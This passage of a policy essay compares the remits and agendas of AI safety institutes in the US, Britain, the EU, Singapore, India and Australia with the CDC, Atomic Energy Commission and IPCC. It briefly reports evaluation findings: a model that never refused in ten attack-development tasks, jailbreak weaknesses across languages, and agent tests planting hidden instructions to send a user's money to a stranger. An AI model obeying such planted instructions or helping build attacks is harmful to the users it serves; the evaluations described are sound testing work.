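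The centre combined results like these into a single scale, on which a 400-point increase multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher should solve it about 91% of the time. On this scale, GLM-5.2 matched an American model from six months earlier in general ability and one from four months earlier in cyber skills. The calculation also uses older tests from the centre's work on DeepSeek, so each assessment extends a series, similar to the British series on cyber tasks.

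Besides general ability, the report covers cyber skills, agent security, and safeguards against cyber and biological misuse. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about cyberattacks but never refused in ten longer tasks that required it to develop an attack. The report has no section on Communist Party narratives, although the administration had asked for tests of them. One report is too little to establish a pattern, but if later assessments also omit these tests, the technical tests will have outlasted one of the administration's own additions.

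### Less influence, and closer to the White House

The June order is a good example of drift because it left the centre's remit unchanged. Lutnick had told the centre to lead *unclassified* evaluations of dangerous abilities, so its remit covered a smaller share of the work that mattered once the government moved its most important cyber tests into a classified process under other agencies. Across the government, the new process was a case of layering, because officials added it without abolishing the old one.

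The centre had little influence over the largest decisions about frontier models that month. Transformer found that the centre's staff seem to have tested one of the restricted Anthropic models, but that the results hardly affected the government's decision to block the models. Several officials close to the president made that decision among themselves. Anthropic's and OpenAI's published safety documents for their models listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had found and none from the American centre, though the centre may have had findings that were confidential.

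By November, officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two anonymous former government officials quoted by the Associated Press in the ABC News article. Critics worried that the White House could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought the arrangement might bring the centre more attention and money. The White House didn't answer specific questions about it.

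An informal reporting line could change the agenda without changing the remit. A researcher who wants to know whether a model discriminates would have to persuade people with little interest in the answer, and so would a researcher who wants to publish a cyber result that embarrasses an American company. If the White House starts using the centre's tests mainly for its own decisions, that will be conversion. So far the only evidence is a report of the request, and there is no known case of the White House altering a finding.

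### Putting the centre into law

Congress could end this series of rewrites by establishing the centre in law. The House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to do so on 25 June 2026, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. The AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), sponsored by the California Republican Jay Obernolte, would create a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" inside NIST. This would be the centre's fourth name. The bill would also authorise twice the centre's present funding.

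The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would have voluntary evaluations cover national and economic security, including cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. This would return nuclear and radiological risks to the written list. The director would also work on seven technical threats, such as tampering with a model or bypassing its safeguards. The bill doesn't mention discrimination, manipulation, emotional dependence or job losses.

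Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, also drafted a much larger bill, the Great American AI Act. It would give the centre a legal basis, move it out of NIST and have it license independent auditors of AI models. It also includes provisions on monitoring AI's effects on workers. But it would override state AI laws for three years, as Kelley (2026) explains in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. By July that provision had left the bill with almost no chance of passing in this Congress, according to Transformer, and its sponsors were trying to pass parts of it separately.

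Neither measure appears to have become law by early December 2026. In late November the centre still had the president's preferred name and the department's six tasks. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The argument for a statute is that it would stop a Commerce Secretary from changing the centre's purpose by press release. Transformer adds that a secure legal position might attract more talented staff. Both are good reasons, but the House bill would have prevented surprisingly few of the changes since 2025.

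| Change | Kind of change | Would the House bill have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness and safety dropped from partners' expected skills, March 2025 | Displacement on a small scale | No, because officials would still choose what to ask of partners |
| New remit without individual rights, June 2025 | Displacement of the text, followed by conversion and layering in practice | Officials couldn't have removed the listed tasks, but individual rights aren't among them |
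| Halt on publication and a classified process elsewhere, June 2026 | Drift for the centre | Only partly: the centre could run classified tests, but publication would be optional |
| New name, September 2026 | Hardly any change in the rules | Yes, for the name in law |
| Informal reporting to the White House, autumn 2026 | Possibly conversion | Probably not, since the bill lets the director send advice straight to White House bodies |

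The bill would let the director decide what to publish, and the Commerce Secretary would appoint the director without a fixed term. A secretary who didn't want the centre to publish could choose a director unlikely to do so. The bill would also stop the centre from publishing information a company had supplied unless the company agreed.

The argument against a statute is that it would turn one government's list of dangers into law. Adding a harm later would require a majority in both houses and the president's signature. Luz Rivas, a Democrat from California, wanted to amend another bill to let NIST study how data centres' energy and water use affects nearby communities. She dropped the amendment at the June meeting because, she said, the majority had threatened to withdraw the whole bill if she proposed it. Anyone who wanted to add discrimination to the centre's statute could expect similar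 opposition.

However, the wording of H.R. 9363 is looser than this argument assumes. One of the centre's general activities would be to measure risks from AI systems, "including" those to national and economic security, and that word doesn't exclude other risks. The director could evaluate any AI system the director considered relevant and take any other action necessary for the general activities. A willing director could use these clauses to justify a study of biased hiring advice. A critic could reply that the centre must avoid unnecessarily duplicating NIST's other AI work, and that fairness belongs in that work.

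A secretary can rewrite a remit set by press release whether or not the centre's director agrees, and the next secretary can rewrite it again. People who want the centre to study discrimination therefore face an awkward choice. Without a statute, a sympathetic administration could quickly add the subject, but its successor could remove it just as quickly. Under the bill, supporters of that research would depend on a director willing to stretch the text, but the text would stay in place until the provisions expired five years after enactment. Congress would then have to decide again what the centre is for.

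## Institutes that began with a broader or different remit

If founding remits shape which harms institutes study, those that began with broader or different remits should by now be studying different harms from the British and American institutes. The institutes of the European Union, Singapore, India and Australia all began with such remits. The European record fits this expectation best and the Australian record worst.

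### The European Union's AI Office

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) made the office responsible for implementing and enforcing the AI Act, which was then close to adoption and covers many uses of AI. The office was to build tests for general-purpose models, investigate developers who might have broken the rules, help national authorities deal with banned and high-risk uses, and help European AI businesses grow. The decision's opening paragraphs mention risks to fundamental rights, so the office could work on discrimination from its first day.

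The European Commission put its AI Office in its digital department and staffed it at first by redeploying officials. The Commission gave the office the duties of a safety institute later, when other governments were forming a network of such bodies, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained*. The centre, a think tank, concluded that the office wasn't really a safety institute. More than 100 days after its launch, the office still had no head of AI safety and no chief scientist, whereas the British institute had published a progress report and hired experienced researchers within 81 days.

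The office's first research plans looked more like the British agenda than its founding text would suggest. It offered outside contractors €9.08 million to help assess general-purpose models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five of the six contracts covered specific risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and "sociotechnical" risks, which depend on how people and institutions use a system. Discrimination probably belongs in the last group. The list of risks for an AI Office workshop included discrimination, disinformation and breaches of privacy alongside weapons and loss of control, according to BABL AI's *European AI Office Seeks Expert Contributions for Workshop on General-Purpose AI Risks*.

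Technopolis Group announced the sociotechnical contract only in February 2026, in *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office*, so results may be some way off. FAR.AI, a non-profit from the AI safety community, leads the work on weapons and is also helping with manipulation, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. The AI Office therefore went to that community for part of its research despite having a broad remit, perhaps because few other groups know how to test models for these dangers.

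The AI Office's latest outputs are more varied. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The office sent developers its first formal questions on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* lists the subjects as cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Copyright, which matters mainly to writers, artists and publishers, is in neither the British nor the American remit.

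*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Office published a draft template for *fundamental rights impact assessments* in November. Some organisations will have to complete one before they use AI for a high-risk purpose, such as deciding who receives public benefits, and send the results to a supervisory authority. A benefits office would have to write down whom its model might harm before the model affected anyone's payments. The template comes closer to addressing discrimination by AI systems in use than anything the British or American institute is known to have produced. But the benefits office would be assessing itself, and the AI Office would not necessarily test the model or interview claimants.

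The timetable also puts frontier risk first. The Act originally set August 2026 for both the rights assessments and enforcement against developers of general-purpose models. Enforcement began on time. But in May 2026 negotiators agreed to amend the Act, an agreement mentioned in the European Commission's *European AI Office*, and the assessments now become compulsory on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned.

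### Singapore

Singapore's institute is the Digital Trust Centre, which opened in June 2022, before ChatGPT's release, with a grant of S$50 million (US$37 million). The Centre for Future Generations lists the institute's subjects as testing, the safe design of models, and ways to show where and how AI has generated content. The institute began with the question of whether people could trust digital products. By autumn 2024, Singapore had attacked a frontier model to look for weaknesses.

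Its best-documented early work as an institute is a test it led for the international network in February 2025, which examined whether models' safeguards work in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Testers took about 700 English prompts from public collections and produced over 6,000 translations in nine languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. They gave the prompts to two models that anyone can download, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people who knew the language checked its judgments.

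On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English. Safeguards were weakest against *jailbreaking*, where a user tries to trick a model into ignoring its rules. On privacy, the models did worse in English than in other languages, by up to 14 percentage points compared with the best language. In several languages, including Cantonese and Kiswahili, models sometimes gave a warning followed by some of the harmful instructions.

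The checkers also found problems with the test itself. Canadian reviewers pointed out that one prompt treated copying T. S. Eliot's "The Waste Land" as a copyright violation, although the copyright expired in Canada in 2016. If a test is translated literally, a model can therefore lose points for helping someone do something legal.

The Singapore institute's exercise covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which are neither catastrophic risks in the usual sense nor forms of discrimination. The institute broadened the range of people whose safety the tests covered more than the range of harms.

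Its latest known publication, from mid-2026, is about how evaluators should test whole AI systems rather than only the models inside them. According to the AI Security Institute, it covers identifying the relevant risks and building realistic test environments. This focus moves closer to the Ada Lovelace Institute's argument that a model's safety depends on its surroundings. It also suits a centre that previously worked on trust in finished products, so the host's past practice explains the focus about as well as the remit does.

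### India

India announced its institute in January 2025, under the government's IndiaAI Mission, and planned it around local harms and languages. The earlier debate in India had a different emphasis from Britain's. Araujo and colleagues noted in 2024 that people working on AI policy in India took safety seriously but were thinking mostly about health, education and agriculture. They suggested that an institute combining safety with the benefits of AI might appeal to developing countries.

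India isn't a member of the international network, so its institute isn't recorded as taking part in the joint tests. Other countries tested models in Telugu and Hindi, and the results support India's interest in languages. In the 2025 multilingual test, the AI judge and the human reviewers disagreed on 15.0% of Telugu answers, more than in any other language except Japanese (18.9%). In a later test of AI agents, when the task was in Telugu, one model's output was in the right language only about half the time.

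These figures come from tests that Singapore led, and they show a gap that an Indian institute could fill. Knowing whether it has done so would require a record of the institute's own projects and spending, which the network's reports don't contain.

### Australia

Australia's AI Safety Institute is the youngest of the four. The government announced it in late 2025, when Australians were already dealing with scams, deepfakes, "nudify" apps and chatbots that had isolated teenagers. Weatherall (2026) reports in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* that Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science and technology, described three tasks for the institute in July 2026: testing new models, helping regulators and other agencies respond to AI's risks and harms, and shaping how companies and governments develop and govern AI. Kate Conroy, the institute's head, said it would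 take on both frontier risks and immediate harms, especially those affecting vulnerable people.

The first projects are narrower. The institute is working with the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, to study what can go wrong when many AI agents interact. It is also working with CSIRO, the national science agency, on alignment. Weatherall does not describe any finished tests or results from either project, or name any project on scams or deepfakes.

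Britain's institute also began mainly with frontier risks despite its broad remit. Australia's case is slightly different because its first partners were already working on these subjects, and a small institute can start faster by joining them. Helping regulators may also produce little that the public can see. Still, present and future harms weren't equally prominent at the start, even though the founding text put them side by side.

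### The international network

Ten governments and government bodies founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its *Mission Statement* (2024) set four priorities: research, testing, shared guidance, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. It recognised the importance of cultural and linguistic diversity but didn't single out any particular harm, so members with very different remits could all sign it.

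In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined what each member did in the three joint tests the network had published by October 2026.

| Joint test | Leaders | Subjects | Members known to have run models |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | One open model on three sets of questions, one of them in 14 languages | Same three |
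| February 2025 | Singapore and Japan; Britain for cybersecurity | Safeguards in ten languages; cyber skills | Singapore, Japan, Britain, Australia |
| July 2025 | Singapore; Britain for cybersecurity | Fraud, leaks of private information and cyber skills in AI agents | Singapore, Britain, Australia, France, South Korea, the EU |

The third test shows most clearly how members with other concerns affected what the network studied. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how testers gave two AI agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools for things like sending email. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent but contained a trap, such as a file with hidden instructions to send the user's money to a stranger. Kenya wrote ten of the tasks, on fraud including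 phishing and impersonation.

One agent passed about 46% of the time on average and the other about 23%. These rates are much lower than in the multilingual test, but they don't measure harmful behavior alone. An agent also failed if it refused an innocent task or couldn't use the tools, and in English roughly 30% of the innocent tasks broke down during execution.

Kenya could add its own fraud tasks, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring guides. Adan and colleagues argue that contributing to a test is different from having authority over it, because the leaders decide what counts as harm and how to measure it. Lack of money doesn't fully explain the division, since Canada is rich and has no recorded role in running models either. The published reports may leave out some of the members' work, and they can't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role.

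The automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. People in Nairobi were best able to spot wrong scores in any network test of whether fraudsters could use an agent against Kenyans, but the people who could change the scoring were in Singapore. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to models and lead at least one part of a test.

Members with broader concerns widened the range of subjects the network studied. Its joint work has covered fraud, privacy and minority languages, as well as cybersecurity, where Britain led the tests. Its methods changed much less, since testers still gave models tasks and scored the results. The shared interest in languages may also come less from the members' remits than from the way the project was organised. Ten members can easily divide a test by language because each brings speakers the others lack, and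 the American institute had run the multilingual questions in the first exercise.

In late 2025 the network's members met in San Diego and replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science", and Britain became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes the change as a new focus on the science behind evaluation. Adan and colleagues found no joint test published after the change. Instead, in 2026 the network completed its first guide to good practice, on topics such as choosing a benchmark and making results comparable.

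Ten governments can agree on such a guide more easily than on a list of dangers. A tester could apply the guide to biased hiring advice as well as to cyberattacks. But the network's next guidance will focus particularly on what agents can do, which is closer to the frontier institutes' interests than to Conroy's concern for vulnerable Australians.

### What else differs between the institutes

The remit is only one of many differences between these bodies, and several of the others could explain the same agendas.

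| Difference | How it varies | What it could explain |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | About A$7 million a year in Australia, A$11 million in Singapore, and £60 million in Britain | Why Britain could run opinion experiments on tens of thousands of people |
| Access to developers | Companies lend Britain unreleased models, while the multilingual test used downloadable ones | Why that test examined everyday safeguards and not the newest dangers |
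| Legal powers | The EU can fine developers | Why its office can ask about copyright without risking its access |
| The host's older habits | The EU office grew out of a department that promotes technology, and Singapore's out of a centre for digital trust | Why the EU office has units for robotics and health, and why Singapore writes about whole systems |
| Founding year | From 2022 for Singapore's centre to late 2025 for Australia's institute | Why Australia began with agents, which were much more capable by then |

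Four cases are too few to show how much each of at least five competing explanations contributes. Adding Britain and the United States hardly helps, because they differ from the other four in most of these ways at once. A better comparison would need two institutes with similar funding, powers and hosts but different remits, and no such pair exists.

An institute with a broad remit can still begin with frontier risks, as Australia's did. Naming a harm in a remit doesn't guarantee lasting work on it. Britain's 2023 remit named bias, but ministers dropped the subject fifteen months later. The European office has done something about discrimination because the AI Act requires it to write the template and sets a date by which other organisations need it. This suggests that a specific duty is more effective than a broad statement of purpose, though one case can't establish that. The case is also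 poor evidence of imprinting, because the requirement is still in force.

### Breadth against depth

An institute that is allowed to study everything could end up with too few people on any one subject, and the EU AI Office is an obvious candidate. It has well over 100 responsibilities, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that it employs more than 140 people, including over 40 in its safety unit. The British institute, with a narrower remit, has more than 100 technical staff alone.

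The safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit had 71 people between them in 2026, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Roughly half of the office therefore worked on other things, including robotics, health and the promotion of European AI. The Commission expects to add about 40 posts to the two enforcement units during 2027, which would bring them to about 111. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a much higher recommendation from the research group Pour Demain, which calls for 160 supervisors for general-purpose models alone in 2030. The new posts are for technology specialists, lawyers, operations specialists and paralegals, and European Commission (2026) lists no separate profile for social scientists, so they will probably deepen enforcement more than research on society.

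The office has been short of people for reasons besides its broad remit. Transformer blames low pay, slow hiring and pressure to represent all the member states, and these would have hampered a narrow office too. The office has begun to close its early gaps. It now has a lead scientific adviser, and it sent its first questions to developers three weeks after its powers took effect.

The trade-off is harder for Australia, whose institute has A$29.4 million over four years, or about A$7.35 million a year. If each technical employee cost A$350,000 a year, an invented figure, and the institute spent nothing on computing, it could employ 21 people, or seven for each of its three tasks. If the seven who test models were split equally among frontier risks, scams, deepfakes and chatbots, each subject would get fewer than two people. Concentrating on one or two subjects, or relying on partners as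 the institute has done, is a reasonable response.

Singapore is the best counterexample to the idea that breadth leads to a thin agenda. Its institute has a small budget and has led or helped to lead all three joint tests. It kept costs down by using public collections of prompts and sharing the checking with other countries. The price was precision. If an agent passes 46% of 156 tasks, the usual 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way:

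1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54 / 156) ≈ 0.08.

A small difference between two languages could therefore easily be chance. To cut the margin of error to 2 percentage points, testers would need about 2,400 tasks per language instead of 156. With two agents and nine languages, people would have to check about 43,000 results instead of about 2,800. Singapore's broad test was good for finding weaknesses that deserve a closer look, but an institute would need far more data to rank languages or track small changes from year to year.

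Studying a subject in depth can also help an institute get the access to models it needs to go deeper. Some AI companies told the Centre for Future Generations that they had chosen to work with the British institute because its work was the best. This evidence is anecdotal, and the British institute also had far more money. If the companies' account is right, a broad institute that spreads its staff thinly may lose access to models as well as precision.

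France's institute proposed a way to manage the trade-off in a 2026 paper, which the AI Security Institute summarises. It recommends that evaluators with few resources first choose which decision their work should inform, then use light tests to look for signs of a problem before studying it in depth. An Australian team could use this approach to compare chatbots' answers to lonely teenagers with their answers to fraudsters, and spend most of its money on whichever looked worse. The approach works less well for harms that appear only after an organisation starts using a system. A light test of the benefits office's fraud model might find nothing wrong, and the institute would then spend its money elsewhere.

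## Older public bodies: how narrow remits fared over decades

The oldest AI institutes are three years old. At that age, the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) was still spending more on malaria than on any other disease, although malaria had disappeared from the states it served. Half a century later, it was studying cancer, workplace hazards and gunshot wounds. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), founded the same year as the CDC, lasted 28 years before Congress split it in two. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has divided its work among three groups since 1988, but its authors now come from many more countries.

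### The CDC: from malaria to gunshot wounds

The CDC grew out of Malaria Control in War Areas, a programme that the US Public Health Service started in 1942 to keep malaria away from military bases in the South. On 1 July 1946 the Service turned the programme into the Communicable Disease Center. The Center began with fewer than 400 staff, mostly engineers and entomologists from the malaria programme, according to its official history (CDC, 1996). Their new remit was much broader than their skills, covering every communicable disease except tuberculosis and venereal disease, which had their own units in Washington.

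Joseph Mountin, the CDC's founder, thought that much of the malaria programme's work would be useful against other diseases. *60 Years of Progress* (Popovic and Snider, 2006) lists this work as answering states' calls for help, investigating outbreaks in the laboratory and the field, and training. Mountin pressed his staff to take on more diseases, but few doctors had the right training, and the CDC had no head of epidemiology until Alexander Langmuir arrived in 1949.

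Within months Langmuir had set up a disease surveillance programme, which collected case reports to track who was falling ill, where and when. It confirmed his suspicion that malaria, the largest item in the CDC's budget, had disappeared long before. The CDC had kept spending on malaria after the danger passed, which is a clear example of imprinting, but the effect was short-lived because Langmuir's programme counted the cases.

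During the Korean War, officials feared biological attacks. Alexander Langmuir, who knew more about biological warfare than anyone else in the Public Health Service, used the opportunity to create the Epidemic Intelligence Service. Its first recruits began training in 1951 and were to watch for biological attacks while investigating ordinary outbreaks. Fear of a catastrophe thus led to funding for people who could study everyday disease. This is the best historical precedent for the argument that starting with catastrophic risk widens an institution's agenda.

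Two crises then secured the CDC's future. In 1955 children caught polio after receiving the new Salk vaccine, and investigators traced the cases to contaminated vaccine from one laboratory in California. Two years later the CDC tracked a huge influenza epidemic. *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories in three countries, similarly credits practical help during outbreaks with winning over Congress and the states.

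The CDC also grew by absorbing other programmes: venereal disease in 1957, tuberculosis in 1960, immunisation in 1961 and foreign quarantine in 1967. It later absorbed the national institute for occupational safety. Meanwhile, its own epidemiologists began working on family planning and chronic disease. In 1970 the agency dropped "communicable" from its name, which *Epidemiological surveillance* attributes to its expansion into chronic disease, smoking, nutrition, the environment and accidents.

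The epidemiologists could move into these subjects because their main method also works for illnesses that aren't caused by germs. To find the source of an outbreak, they compare people who fell ill with similar people who didn't, and look for something the first group did more often. In 1980 these comparisons linked toxic shock syndrome to one brand of tampon. Later in the decade the CDC studied whether contraceptive pills and hormone treatment affected women's risk of cancer.

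By the early 1990s the CDC was paying for similar research on guns. A 1993 study it funded found that people who kept a gun at home were more likely to die by homicide there. The National Rifle Association and its allies in Congress accused the agency of campaigning. In 1996 Congress added the Dickey Amendment to the budget, which barred the CDC from using its injury-prevention money to "advocate or promote gun control". Congress also redirected $2.6 million, the amount the CDC had spent on firearm research the year before, to the study of brain injuries.

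According to the CDC's official history, published three months before the clause became law, "hardly anyone objected to the pursuit of germs" in 1946. The clause didn't forbid research on gun violence, but managers couldn't be sure what Congress would treat as advocacy, and the CDC funded very little such research for more than twenty years. Congress stated in 2018 that the agency could study the causes of gun violence, but didn't provide new money for this until the 2020 budget.

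Outside events explain the CDC's agenda better than its remit does. The 1946 text allowed work on most infections, but the agency needed a war and two epidemics to build the staff and reputation for that work. It later studied chronic disease and injury, which the text didn't cover. Its staff's methods influenced how it studied these subjects, and Congress stopped work on the one subject that legislators found intolerable.

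Much of this was arguably not widening, because the CDC acquired programmes that already existed. The government moved the tuberculosis programme and its work to Atlanta, for example, so the country may have studied no more diseases than before, only in fewer agencies. This objection doesn't apply to the work on chronic disease, which the CDC's own epidemiologists began.

### The Atomic Energy Commission: promoter and regulator

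Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to run the country's atomic programme, which was then mostly military. In 1954 it rewrote the remit so that the AEC would continue making weapons, encourage private companies to build nuclear power stations, and protect the public from the hazards of those stations. Walker (2000), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation*, calls these roles "in many respects inseparable and incompatible". Walker was the historian of the agency that later took over the AEC's regulatory work.

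Officials at the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) considered safety, but they more readily assumed that someone would solve a safety problem than that someone would build a reactor. In 1956 a group of power companies applied to build a fast breeder, a reactor that produces more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's expert advisers reported that they had too little information to be sure it would be safe there. The commissioners approved construction by three votes to one, on condition that the companies settle the safety questions before starting the reactor. They refused to give the governor of Michigan a copy of the advisers' report.

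The same priorities affected safety research. By the late 1960s companies were ordering reactors much larger than any in operation, and engineers worried that if a large pipe broke, the core might lose its cooling water and melt. The AEC was building a test reactor to study such accidents, but it moved money from this and other safety projects to developing breeder reactors.

In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers working for the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ran preliminary tests on a model core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power station. About 90% of the emergency cooling water escaped through the simulated pipe break without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the result was far from conclusive. The AEC nevertheless tried to keep it from the public, and even from the congressional committee that oversaw the agency. Its chairman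 also asked the White House budget office for more money for safety research on ordinary reactors, which he had never done before.

The wording of the remit mattered most in a dispute over heated water. Power stations took in river water for cooling and usually returned it 10 to 20 degrees Fahrenheit warmer, which could harm fish. When critics asked the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to regulate this, it replied that the 1954 Atomic Energy Act gave it authority only over radiation, and the federal courts agreed. But when members of Congress proposed to extend its authority, the AEC opposed them unless coal and oil plants had to meet the same conditions. The act did limit the agency, but the AEC also had a reason to want the limit kept, because it was responsible for promoting nuclear power.

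### Gofman, Tamplin and low doses of radiation

The AEC's best-known dispute over radiation research began inside one of its own laboratories. In 1962 it asked Livermore, a weapons laboratory in California, to set up a biomedical division. Nuclear tests in Nevada had contaminated milk in Utah with radioactive iodine, and some commissioners hoped medical advice would prevent another such scandal. This account comes from the division's founder, the chemist and physician John Gofman, in the Department of Energy's *Oral History of Dr. John W. Gofman, M.D., Ph.D* (1995).

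Gofman thought the AEC's medical research suffered because many of the people who ran it were radiologists. Doctors had for decades given children X-ray doses of 200 to 400 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) for supposedly enlarged glands. They saw no harm within a year and assumed there was none, but the cancers appeared decades later. If Gofman was right, the first staff brought a belief about how soon harm should appear, and this belief narrowed what the AEC looked for.

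He was hardly a neutral witness, and told his interviewers that he hadn't "got a good thing to say" about the AEC. His account is also complicated by Walker's history, according to which most scientists had given up the idea of a harmless dose by the early 1940s, at least for genetic damage, and the AEC tightened its limits when outside experts recommended it. Whether small doses caused cancer was still unresolved.

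In 1969 the AEC asked Livermore to assess the physicist Ernest Sternglass's claim that fallout from weapons tests had killed about 400,000 infants. Gofman's colleague Arthur Tamplin concluded that Sternglass had greatly exaggerated, but that up to about 4,000 deaths were possible. According to Calabrese's *The Gofman-Tamplin Cancer Risk Controversy*, the AEC wanted Tamplin to publish this in a specialist genetics journal rather than the widely read *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Tamplin published in the *Bulletin* anyway. Calabrese is critical of both Gofman's and Tamplin's science but relies on Gofman for the account of what the AEC wanted.

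That October, Gofman and Tamplin estimated how many cancers would result if every American received the average dose that the AEC's rules allowed for the population, 0.17 rem a year. (A rem is a unit of dose adjusted for biological damage.) Calabrese reconstructs their calculation:

1. Over 30 years, 0.17 rem a year adds up to about 5 rem.
2. They assumed that each rem raises the cancer rate by 1%, so 5 rem raises it by 5%.
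3. They took the normal rate to be 280 cases a year per 100,000 people, and 5% of that is 14.
4. For the roughly 100 million Americans over 30, this comes to 14,000 extra cases a year.
5. They added 2,000 because young children are more sensitive to radiation, for a total of 16,000.

They later doubled the assumed risk per rem, which gave 32,000. (Walker gives the first estimate as 17,000.)

The AEC objected that Gofman and Tamplin had extrapolated from much higher doses, and that the whole country couldn't receive the dose allowed at a power station's fence. Both points were reasonable. In 1968 most stations released less than 1% of their permitted radioactive gas. If everyone had received 1% of the permitted dose, the same calculation would give 160 cases a year instead of 16,000. Calabrese adds that expert committees a decade later put the risk about ten times lower, which would reduce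 the figure to 16. Gofman and Tamplin had a fair point about what the rules allowed, but their numbers were a poor guide to the stations' actual releases.

The AEC responded in June 1971 by proposing design targets that would cut permitted releases about a hundredfold. It also responded by withdrawing funding for twelve of Tamplin's thirteen staff the following year, according to The Nation's *John Gofman’s Nuclear Courage*, which is sympathetic to Gofman. It later threatened the $250,000 that paid for Gofman's cancer research, and he resigned.

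By then, scientists outside the AEC had taken up the question. Gofman's Senate testimony in early 1970 had led the National Academy of Sciences to form a committee on low doses of radiation. The committee recommended assuming that any dose, however small, raises the risk of cancer in proportion to its size. The Environmental Protection Agency adopted this assumption and later applied it to chemicals too.

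### Why Congress split the AEC

In the 1950s, congressional staff considered separating promotion from regulation but decided against it, mainly because they thought an agency that only regulated would struggle to recruit experts. Even so, the regulators were badly overworked by 1970. Walker reports that their numbers had grown by about 50% in five years while their caseload had grown by about 600%, so each had nearly five times as much work.

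Disputes over cooling systems, hot water and radiation had damaged the AEC's credibility, and critics had begun to compare it to a fox guarding a henhouse. In 1971 a federal court ruled that it had made "a mockery" of a new environmental law. But the decisive pressure to split the AEC came from the oil embargo of 1973–74. A split suited both President Nixon, who asked Congress for a separate agency that could license nuclear power stations faster, and the many critics who wanted a stricter one.

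President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974, and the Atomic Energy Commission's two successors opened the following January, according to Wellock and Boyle's *Atomic Fission* (2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over research and development. The latter became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977.

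The AEC's remit is the best explanation of what it neglected, though the remit that matters is the one from 1954, not the founding act. In 1954 Congress told the agency both to make the nuclear industry grow and to find fault with it. Pressure from the congressional committee is a rival explanation. The committee kept pressing for more reactors and threatened to make the government build them if companies wouldn't, whereas the 1954 act also required the AEC to protect the public and didn't put promotion first. This pressure is probably the better explanation for the breeder programme. But the remit itself kept the AEC from regulating the hot water that reactors discharged. The courts confirmed that the agency had no power to do so, and it gained that power only when Congress changed the law.

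### The climate panel: the same three groups, different authors

Governments set up the IPCC in 1988 to assess published research on climate change, and it does no research of its own. They divided the work among three groups, which today cover the physical science, the effects of climate change and how to adapt to them, and ways to reduce emissions. Tandon (2023), in *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades*, counted the people who wrote each group's main reports. The last column is calculated from those counts.

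| Reports | Physical science | Impacts | Responses | Physical science as a share of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 34 | 33 | 36 | 33% |
| 1995 | 76 | 242 | 62 | 20% |
| 2001 | 130 | 201 | 136 | 28% |
| 2007 | 165 | 218 | 190 | 29% |
| 2013–14 | 255 | 292 | 272 | 31% |
| 2021–23 | 233 | 262 | 228 | 32% |

The number of authors grew sevenfold, but physical science has almost the same share of them as at the start. Its share was low in 1995 because the impacts group temporarily also covered the technical side of cutting emissions. Each group has its own leaders and writes its own report, so each needs a full set of authors whatever happens in the other two.

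The groups correspond only roughly to disciplines, because an economist and an engineer may work on the same chapter. Imbalances can also arise within a group. *Changing role of integrated assessment modeling* (Gusheva et al., 2024) discusses complaints that some disciplines have more weight in the assessments than others, which it calls an "epistemic hierarchy".

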